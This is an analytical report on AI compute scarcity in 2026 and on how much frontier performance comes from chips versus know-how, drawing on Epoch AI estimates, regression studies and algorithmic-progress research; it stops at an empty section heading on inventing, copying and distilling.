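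The sellers expect the shortage to last. SK Hynix says it will continue until 2030 and has already promised more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to customers with long-term contracts. Gerry Chen, head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, says his suppliers deliver less than they agreed to, so the company has to buy the rest at prices 30–50% higher. He warns of a point where "even money can't buy goods".

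Both companies gain from high prices, and Team Group has just had record sales, but the price increases are real. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who does not sell memory, expects new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028.

The memory shortage does not put a hard limit on AI chips, however. AI companies are outbidding the makers of phones and computers for memory, and the research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. AI companies can keep getting more memory at a higher price as long as they can take it from other products. Memory makers have a reason to limit how many factories they build, since the shortage could end in overcapacity, as *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) warns.

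TSMC faces a similar risk. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, told Scientific American in *What is the AI compute crunch* that a chip factory has to run close to full capacity to pay for itself, so TSMC is reluctant to build one based on a customer's most ambitious forecast.

There is less public evidence about packaging. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that bottlenecks in memory and packaging were making it harder for ordinary businesses to get AI chips, but it is difficult to say which was worse.

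Electricity and buildings limit how soon companies can use the chips they buy. CEPA, a think tank, published an opinion piece warning that data centres can wait years for a connection to the US power grid. Developers can generate their own power with gas turbines, but Heim says turbine makers are unprepared for the sudden demand after a decade of flat sales. Microsoft had money it could not spend on time. According to its accounts, it planned to invest about $50 billion in the third quarter but managed only $45.2 billion, partly because other companies delivered computing facilities late.

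A fivefold rise in memory prices suggests that power is not the main limit everywhere. If it were, unused chips would pile up and chipmakers would order less memory. CoreWeave also cut the time it takes to put new hardware into service from about three months in May 2025 to only weeks by the end of that year. Power can still be the tightest limit at a particular site, or for a company that needs a gigawatt in one place.

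### The shortage of spring 2026

Customers noticed the chip shortage in March 2026. Some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at busy times, and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had already lowered a default thinking setting in Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *AI's compute wars* also reports outages. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, as demand for its own programming tool surged.

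Usage limits alone are weak evidence of a worldwide shortage. A heavy user on a flat monthly subscription can cost a lab ten times as much as a light one, so labs would need some limits even if chips were plentiful. Heim also points out that labs can raise prices to deal with excess demand, but were choosing to ration use instead. When Anthropic tightened its limits, OpenAI said it would double its own, so at least one competitor had spare capacity.

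Anthropic's shortage resulted partly from its own caution. Labs often have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that a large mistake could bankrupt the company. Then demand grew faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. If its compute was growing fourfold a year, compute rose by only about 40% in that time. More cash in March would not have helped much, because Anthropic would have needed to order the capacity many months earlier.

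Prices are better evidence that the shortage went beyond one company. In May, Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft already had more demand for AI computing in the winter than they could meet, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's response showed how far money could solve the problem. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If that paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, nearly three times the usual $2. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but You also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

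Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. A lab with enough cash could therefore get many more chips within six months if it accepted the price. The cost of each extra chip rose as Anthropic bought more, whereas the simple model of the bottleneck assumes a fixed limit on how many chips a lab can get.

### How much of the world's compute the leading labs use

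Anthropic could find extra chips so quickly because others held most of the world's AI compute. You's estimate is that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which is higher than Epoch AI's January count of more than 15 million. About 16 million of them were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three used 20–30% of the compute in operation. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but their frontier labs compete for it with the rest of each company. Google rents out much of its compute, and Meta needs much of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. You's rough guess is that the two labs used about 15% of the world's compute.

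The five labs with the most compute therefore used less than half of the total. Other companies used the rest to run openly available language models, generate images and video, recommend products and do scientific research. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on a leaked internal memo in which OpenAI guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. The estimates of how Google and Meta divide their compute internally are mostly guesswork.

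OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's has grown about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates hold for both companies and the world, their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year. It reaches 36% after two years, 63% after four and more than 80% after five. They would run short of chips well before then, because Google and Meta want the same chips for their own models.

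Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. Hyperscalers' spending has been growing 70% a year, and each dollar has typically bought about 30% more computing power than the year before. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). Actual growth in 2025 was closer to threefold, still well short of fourfold. To sustain fourfold growth, You calculates, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would require both willing investors and suppliers able to build the factories, so money and chips could both become limits at that point.

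Until new memory factories open, extra spending across the industry will mostly raise chip prices. A single lab can still buy a larger share of the supply, as Anthropic did in the Colossus deal, which left xAI with less capacity.

### Smaller developers

Most developers can't bid on anything like that scale. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The other companies whose main business is developing models each had less than $1 billion in the latest available figures, from late 2025 or 2026. They include the French company Mistral, the Chinese labs, and xAI before SpaceX took it over.

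A final training run the size of Grok 4's, which came to $694 million in the earlier calculation, would cost $902 million after a 30% price rise. A developer with revenue of $1 billion would have to spend almost all of it on one run, before paying for experiments, staff or running the finished model for customers. Investors can make up the difference, as they did for xAI, which had more than half a million H100-equivalents despite its low revenue. Few other developers have found investors willing to pay for that many chips.

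Borrowing is harder for small developers as well. Lenders accepted Anthropic's promises largely because Broadcom and Google backed them, and both expected to sell far more hardware as a result. Smaller cloud companies also rely on richer customers to raise money. Nebius, for example, did so with a deal in which Meta agreed to buy any capacity Nebius could not sell elsewhere. A new developer with few customers has little to offer a guarantor.

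Such a developer can still rent chips by the hour, but it has to compete on price with far richer companies. A budget of $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours at $2 each, enough to run about 28,500 chips for a year. At $2.60, the same budget pays for about 22,000. Small developers run out of money long before the world runs out of chips, so extra supply helps them mainly by lowering the rent.

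## How much of a model's performance comes from know-how?

More compute explains most of the measured progress at the frontier up to early 2025, though its share is less certain than the usual figure of 80–90% suggests. Know-how saves the most compute in smaller models and helps determine which lab leads among those with similar numbers of chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the main statistical evidence, from a comparison of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

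### Separating compute from know-how

The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and adjusted them for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute with the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. Log-odds suit test scores because gains get harder as a model approaches 100%.

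β measures the effect of compute, and the estimate is 0.789. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

The other terms cover everything except compute. The period term has one value for each of three periods, so it captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer term has one value for each company, so it captures any lasting advantage a company has, such as better engineers or better data. This is the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The model term covers whatever remains, such as an unusually good choice of settings.

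Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

Compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

The period effect for models from the last period is 0.692, which means that a developer in late 2022 or early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Period and developer together explained about 21%, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

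To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attributed 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, which is the source of the 80–90% figure. The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its compute by OpenAI's standards.

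Developers appear to differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 10, 9 and 13 times, but they are so imprecise that these companies might have had no advantage over small developers. The study's results therefore don't show how the frontier labs rank in know-how.

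Models from the same developer also varied in efficiency. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so a company's know-how evidently doesn't improve all its models equally. Some of the variation probably reflects the models' purposes rather than the developer's skill, since a model tuned for conversation may do worse on an exam.

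### How much depends on the compute estimates

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their largest models used, so for these models Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect, which they acknowledged were very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Evidence about OpenAI's cluster suggests that the run used far less compute than the study's figure. At 40% utilisation, Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster's size and the run's length imply 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle of that range, about 2.7 × 10²⁶, is one-fifteenth of the study's figure. A separate Epoch AI list gives an even lower estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch AI marks as low-precision.

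A similar problem seems to affect DeepSeek-V3, the best model left when the researchers repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect figures. They put its compute at 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the researchers probably counted parameters that were inactive for most tokens.

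These errors matter a great deal for the main result. The table keeps the study's slope of 0.789 and changes only the compute estimate:

| Gain over Llama 2 70B | Compute estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 2's compute | Share of gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, study's figure | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000 | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, from the cluster | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 340 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3, study's figure | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 79 | 81% |
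| DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI's figure for R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 30% |

A share above 100% means that other factors lowered the score. After the correction, scale is still the main explanation for GPT-4.5's score, but know-how becomes the main one for DeepSeek-V3's. The corrections are rough because the slope comes from the study's compute figures. If the figures for the largest models were lower, the slope would probably be steeper, which would partly restore scale's share.

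Even with better compute data, the regression would explain only differences between models, so it couldn't measure the contribution of methods that every leading lab already uses, however essential they are. If a lab's methods improve as its budget grows, the regression may also attribute some of that improvement to compute. The result therefore doesn't mean that a newcomer could get 80–90% of the way to the frontier by buying chips.

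### Reasoning models, other tests and borrowed data

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, before much of the growth in reinforcement learning. They also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

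GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example of what the study missed. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a lab cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one that cost about $200 million.

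That is a large gain from know-how at the frontier, but OpenAI needed a lot of compute to achieve it. Its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5.

The estimates also depend on the choice of test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, scale still accounted for about three-quarters of frontier performance, but know-how made more difference than it did on MMLU-Pro. The gain from shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the efficiency gap between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Some developers had probably focused on mathematics.

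A single benchmark score can hide a model's weaknesses. GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the study, but many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Microsoft's 60-fold advantage is the hardest result to take at face value. Its models in this period were mostly the small Phi series. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier Phi models "largely distill" the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, meaning they learned from text GPT-4 had produced. Microsoft also trained phi-4 mostly on text written by AI models. The regression counts the compute Microsoft used to train its own models but not the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it can't separate the skill of Microsoft's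 researchers from their access to a stronger model.

Phi-4's mathematical skill was real, though. The model has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is between a sixtieth and a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that served as its teacher. Yet phi-4 scored 80.4% on a mathematics test where GPT-4o scored 74.6%, so it can't have learned only by copying GPT-4o. It also did well on American school mathematics competitions held after Microsoft had finished collecting the training data, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

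Phi-4 scored 70.4% on MMLU-Pro, close to GPT-4o's 73.0%. But on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. The 60-fold figure would probably be very different if the study had used SimpleQA.

### Companies that had money and chips

If money and chips were enough, every rich company with a large stock of chips should be at the frontier. The table compares Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by five labs with the labs' best scores on a broad index of AI ability by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Most of the index relies on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

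| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Best score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 50 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 58 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | No higher than 50 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | No higher than 50 |

Anthropic led with roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and three-quarters of Google DeepMind's. This comparison is loose, because the compute figures are uncertain and ten months older than the scores, and Anthropic rented much more compute in between. Still, the lab with the most compute had less than three times as much as the lab with the least. By Mertens and colleagues' estimate, tripling compute raises a score of 50% to only 59%. Better methods, or a better choice of what to work on, can easily reverse a difference of that size.

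Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. In February 2025 it released Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. So a new company with enough money could get close to the frontier in about two years. But xAI hired experienced researchers from older labs at the start, so its history doesn't show what chips could do without know-how.

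xAI may have used its chips badly. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* suggests that xAI could be getting less than 10% of its chips' rated speed. If so, a lab running at 40% would need fewer than a quarter as many chips for the same work. The regression, by contrast, rates xAI as more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, which is another reason not to rely on its estimates for individual frontier labs.

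SpaceX has since taken over xAI, and the lab's models have improved. *SpaceXAI debuts Grok 4.6 model to challenge rival frontier systems* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max in August 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from better methods, because the lab added scale and outside know-how at the same time. It trained the previous version, Grok 4.5, with Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, and gave it three times as many parameters as the model before, according to 华尔街见闻's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4*.

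In November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. SpaceX still did not have the best model. However, it rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its own researchers can't use all of it.

Meta is better evidence that know-how can hold a company back, because it had money, chips and an established research group. It used an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. But Behemoth did not clearly beat the best models from other labs. Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller version released in April 2025, was also a setback. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says it "squashed" the momentum that DeepSeek had given to openly available models.

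Meta responded by setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hiring heavily from its competitors. The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in 2026 and made Meta competitive again, but did not put it in the lead. The hiring may have helped, but Meta was also adding chips and changing its research priorities, so we can't tell how much from the release date alone. Muse Spark may trail the leading models because it is much smaller, so its ranking doesn't prove that the new team is weak.

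Epoch AI lists Amazon among the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Amazon model was among the top six on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. This is only weak evidence that Amazon lacks know-how, because Amazon may give its own model builders relatively few of its chips and may prefer to earn money by renting chips out.

A rich company may also have no frontier model of its own because a contract has restricted it, as happened at Microsoft. In *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, Mustafa Suleyman explains that a new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 freed Microsoft to pursue the most advanced AI independently. Microsoft had relied on OpenAI's models until then, and only afterwards started assembling a team and building clusters large enough for the purpose.

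### How far money can buy know-how

A lab that lacks know-how can try to hire people who have it. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. At DeepSeek, junior researchers earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000, including two extra months' pay. After adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI suspects that pay is one reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

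These salaries are small next to the cost of compute. OpenAI's research group had about 500 people in late 2025, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen. Paying each of them $350,000 would cost $175 million a year, or about 2% of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2025. Even at ten times that salary, the total would be less than a fifth of the compute spending.

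Labs therefore have good reason to pay very large sums for a researcher who can use the chips better. If one person's idea saved 1% of a $9 billion annual compute budget, it would be worth $90 million a year. Chen's group had about 300 projects competing for compute, so much of the skill lay in choosing which to support.

This reasoning helps explain why labs competed so hard for staff in 2025. Meta recruited aggressively from other labs, and Chen described OpenAI as facing constant attempts to take its staff. Hiring from a rival can bring a lab experienced people quickly, but the rival loses them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth in AI-lab headcount of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT, while research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. The first figure may include sales and support staff, so the two are not directly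 comparable. But the gap suggests that leading labs have expanded much faster than the supply of people who can do the research.

Know-how spreads when researchers change labs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and others have moved the other way. They take with them knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Richer labs tend to benefit more because they can offer higher pay and more compute for experiments. Labs can also work out an idea without hiring its inventors. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

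Hiring still can't supply everything. A new group has to build its software and data, learn to work together and run its own experiments. Meta had plenty of money for researchers in 2025, but it did not have the best model by October 2026. A year or so may be too little time, or Meta may have hired the wrong people, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

Money can now also buy research labour in the form of coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test code and run on chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, priced at what customers would pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over more of the research, a lab with more compute will also be able to develop know-how faster.

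### Frontier models and small models

Know-how saves the most compute when a developer wants to match an existing level of performance with a smaller model. Mertens and colleagues looked for the model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least training compute. At the start of 2023 it was Google's Flan-UL2, which took about 10²³·¹ FLOP. By the end of the study it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. They attributed the reduction about equally to shared progress and the developers' own methods.

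Much of this saving depended on an earlier, larger model. Nvidia made Minitron by removing the least important parts of a model with 15 billion parameters, then training the smaller version to imitate the original, using only 94 billion tokens (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*). The study counts the compute for this second stage but leaves out the original model, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, six times as much as Flan-UL2.

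The saving is therefore much smaller for a company that must first train the large model than for one that already has it or can download one. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that training all three models from scratch would take 1.8 times as much compute as training the 15-billion-parameter model and deriving the two smaller ones from it.

A frontier lab has no stronger public model to shrink or imitate, so it has to discover methods itself, as OpenAI did with reasoning. This usually takes a lot of compute. Such discoveries can be worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training, but competitors soon learn to reproduce them. Cloutier and colleagues found that developers of openly available models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model on a set of benchmarks, and only five to six months to match the first models that could reliably carry out long tasks on a computer.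 A lead in know-how at the frontier may therefore last less than a year, unless the leader keeps making discoveries.

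## Can better methods make up for fewer chips?

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can probably use better methods to match the leader's current model in one or two years. It is unlikely to catch up with the leader, because the leader can apply most of the same methods to ten times as much compute. How many years behind it remains depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that vary widely.

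### How fast methods improve

The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law, in which methods improve at a steady rate, to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year, which researchers usually round to threefold. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms.

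More recent estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, gives the highest. It groups models by their scores on Artificial Analysis's index and tracks the least training compute used to reach each score. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. But the rates for single score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, because each trend line was based on only two to eight models.

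This method can give a misleading estimate when it relies on a single pair of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that extrapolating from this pair would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. The paper's main statistical model gives a sixfold gain a year.

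Experiments with small models give much lower rates of efficiency improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different pairings of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a competition to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The records imply an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year.

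Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 16-fold and 60-fold figures measure how quickly a follower can repeat a known result with less compute. A follower knows the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs without counting the leader's compute in its own total. Ho and colleagues' figure covers only pre-training, while the faster estimates include some of the gains from reasoning models. Recent models may also look more efficient than they are because developers have tuned them for the tests.

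The estimate also depends on statistical assumptions. The 2024 method treats all labs as having equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that correcting this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the confidence interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

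*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that matches between estimates of different quantities are weak support for a common rate of progress. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better methods. This is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but they measured the compute for training models rather than the cost of running them.

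Whether the gains come from algorithms or data also matters, because a lab with few chips can still improve its data. Collecting and filtering text doesn't require a frontier-sized cluster. In the small-model experiment, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, far less than the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied. The benefit of better data may be smaller in larger models, which have more capacity to spare for low-quality text.

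### Why some methods favour the lab with more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether a method's benefit depends on how much compute a lab has. They describe the benefit as a function f(C), where a lab using the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. The method helps all labs equally if f is the same at every scale, but helps the largest labs most if f rises with C.

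The team compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other improvements had small effects that didn't change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

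| Change in methods | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and training text (the Chinchilla correction) | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| **Total** | **about 3,360-fold** |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total savings on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

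The figures also give a rough idea of how much a large lab gains. Measured against an LSTM, the estimated saving grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so f(C) rises roughly as C^0.35. In the simple model from the start, effective compute is A × C, so it would rise roughly as C^1.35. If two labs switch from LSTMs to Transformers and one has ten times the compute of the other, the larger lab gains 2.2 times as much from the switch. Its tenfold lead in compute becomes about a 22-fold lead in effective compute, measured against an LSTM.

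The lead doesn't keep growing by itself after the switch to Transformers. Measured in Transformer compute, the gap between the two labs is still tenfold, and it widens again only if somebody finds another method whose advantage grows with scale. A single rate of algorithmic progress can mislead for the same reason. Ever larger Transformers seem to improve rapidly when compared with LSTMs, even if nobody has invented anything new.

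These numbers come from very small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope would greatly change the total. The paper also leaves out post-training and relies on other people's estimates for data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

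Gundlach's later study of the GPT-2 competition found no sign that the winning techniques worked better in larger models, and gains were slightly stronger in small ones. But the contestants made many small refinements to one design, whereas the 2025 result depends on two large changes. Both findings can be true if most improvements help labs of all sizes about equally and a few favour the largest.

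*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view by sorting well-known methods into two groups. "Compute-independent" methods give similar gains at any scale, while "compute-dependent" ones give most of their benefit at large scale. Drawing on earlier papers, it estimated that the Transformer, a compute-dependent method, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. It estimated a factor of 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are also compute-dependent. These estimates are rough, and Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts with only a factor of 2.

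Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of two sizes and measured how much each method saved. A figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | What it does | Group | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory, mainly when the model is in use | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
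| Rotary position encoding | Records how far apart tokens are | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network stable | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Does the same arithmetic with less movement of data | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with size but never beat the baseline. The combined saving from the other three fell by almost half, although they are supposed to work equally well at every scale. The experiment covered only two sizes, and its runs stopped at a twelfth of full training, so it gives little support to the classification.

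Some methods clearly help small models, so Sanderson and colleagues reasonably conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot stop it. But these methods don't necessarily close a gap between labs, because a lab with 100,000 chips can adopt rotary position encoding as easily as a lab with 10,000.

### Does finding better methods take chips?

A method that helps mainly at large scale may still take little compute to discover. The Transformer is one of the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 working at 40% of its rated speed could repeat them in a little over a day.

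A quarter of the 36 improvements took almost no computation to develop, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers didn't have to train whole models to check them. Some of these still needed a large cluster. For example, ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips, took negligible computation but required hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

The computing power of the hardware used to develop a typical improvement has grown about 2.1-fold a year, while computing power per dollar has grown only about 1.3-fold. Falling prices therefore explain only part of the growth, and researchers are also spending more on each improvement. Barnett points out that a shortage of chips might reverse this growth. Researchers with few chips could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that take less computing power to develop.

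Testing new methods is the harder part for a lab with few chips. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that can run only small experiments may adopt methods that fail at large scale or reject ones that would have worked. For example, it would reject sparse attention if it judged the method by Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model.

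The two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu have very different consequences for a lab that hopes to replace missing chips with more researchers. Both use a standard economic formula:

Research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to the leader's. σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The equal weights of ½ are an assumption for this example. Suppose a lab has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. With Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ, 2.58, its research effort is 46% of the leader's, and it could match the leader by employing 2.5 times as many researchers. If compute and labour are perfect complements, which is close to their second estimate, its research effort is only 10% of the leader's, and hiring more researchers doesn't raise it.

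The second estimate is less discouraging for a small lab than it seems, because K in that estimate counts near-frontier experiments, not raw compute. A lab whose research budget and largest models are both a tenth of the leader's can run as many experiments as the leader, each a tenth of the size. It falls behind only if it tries to train models as large as the leader's, or if results from the smaller experiments are misleading.

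### Inventing, copying and distilling

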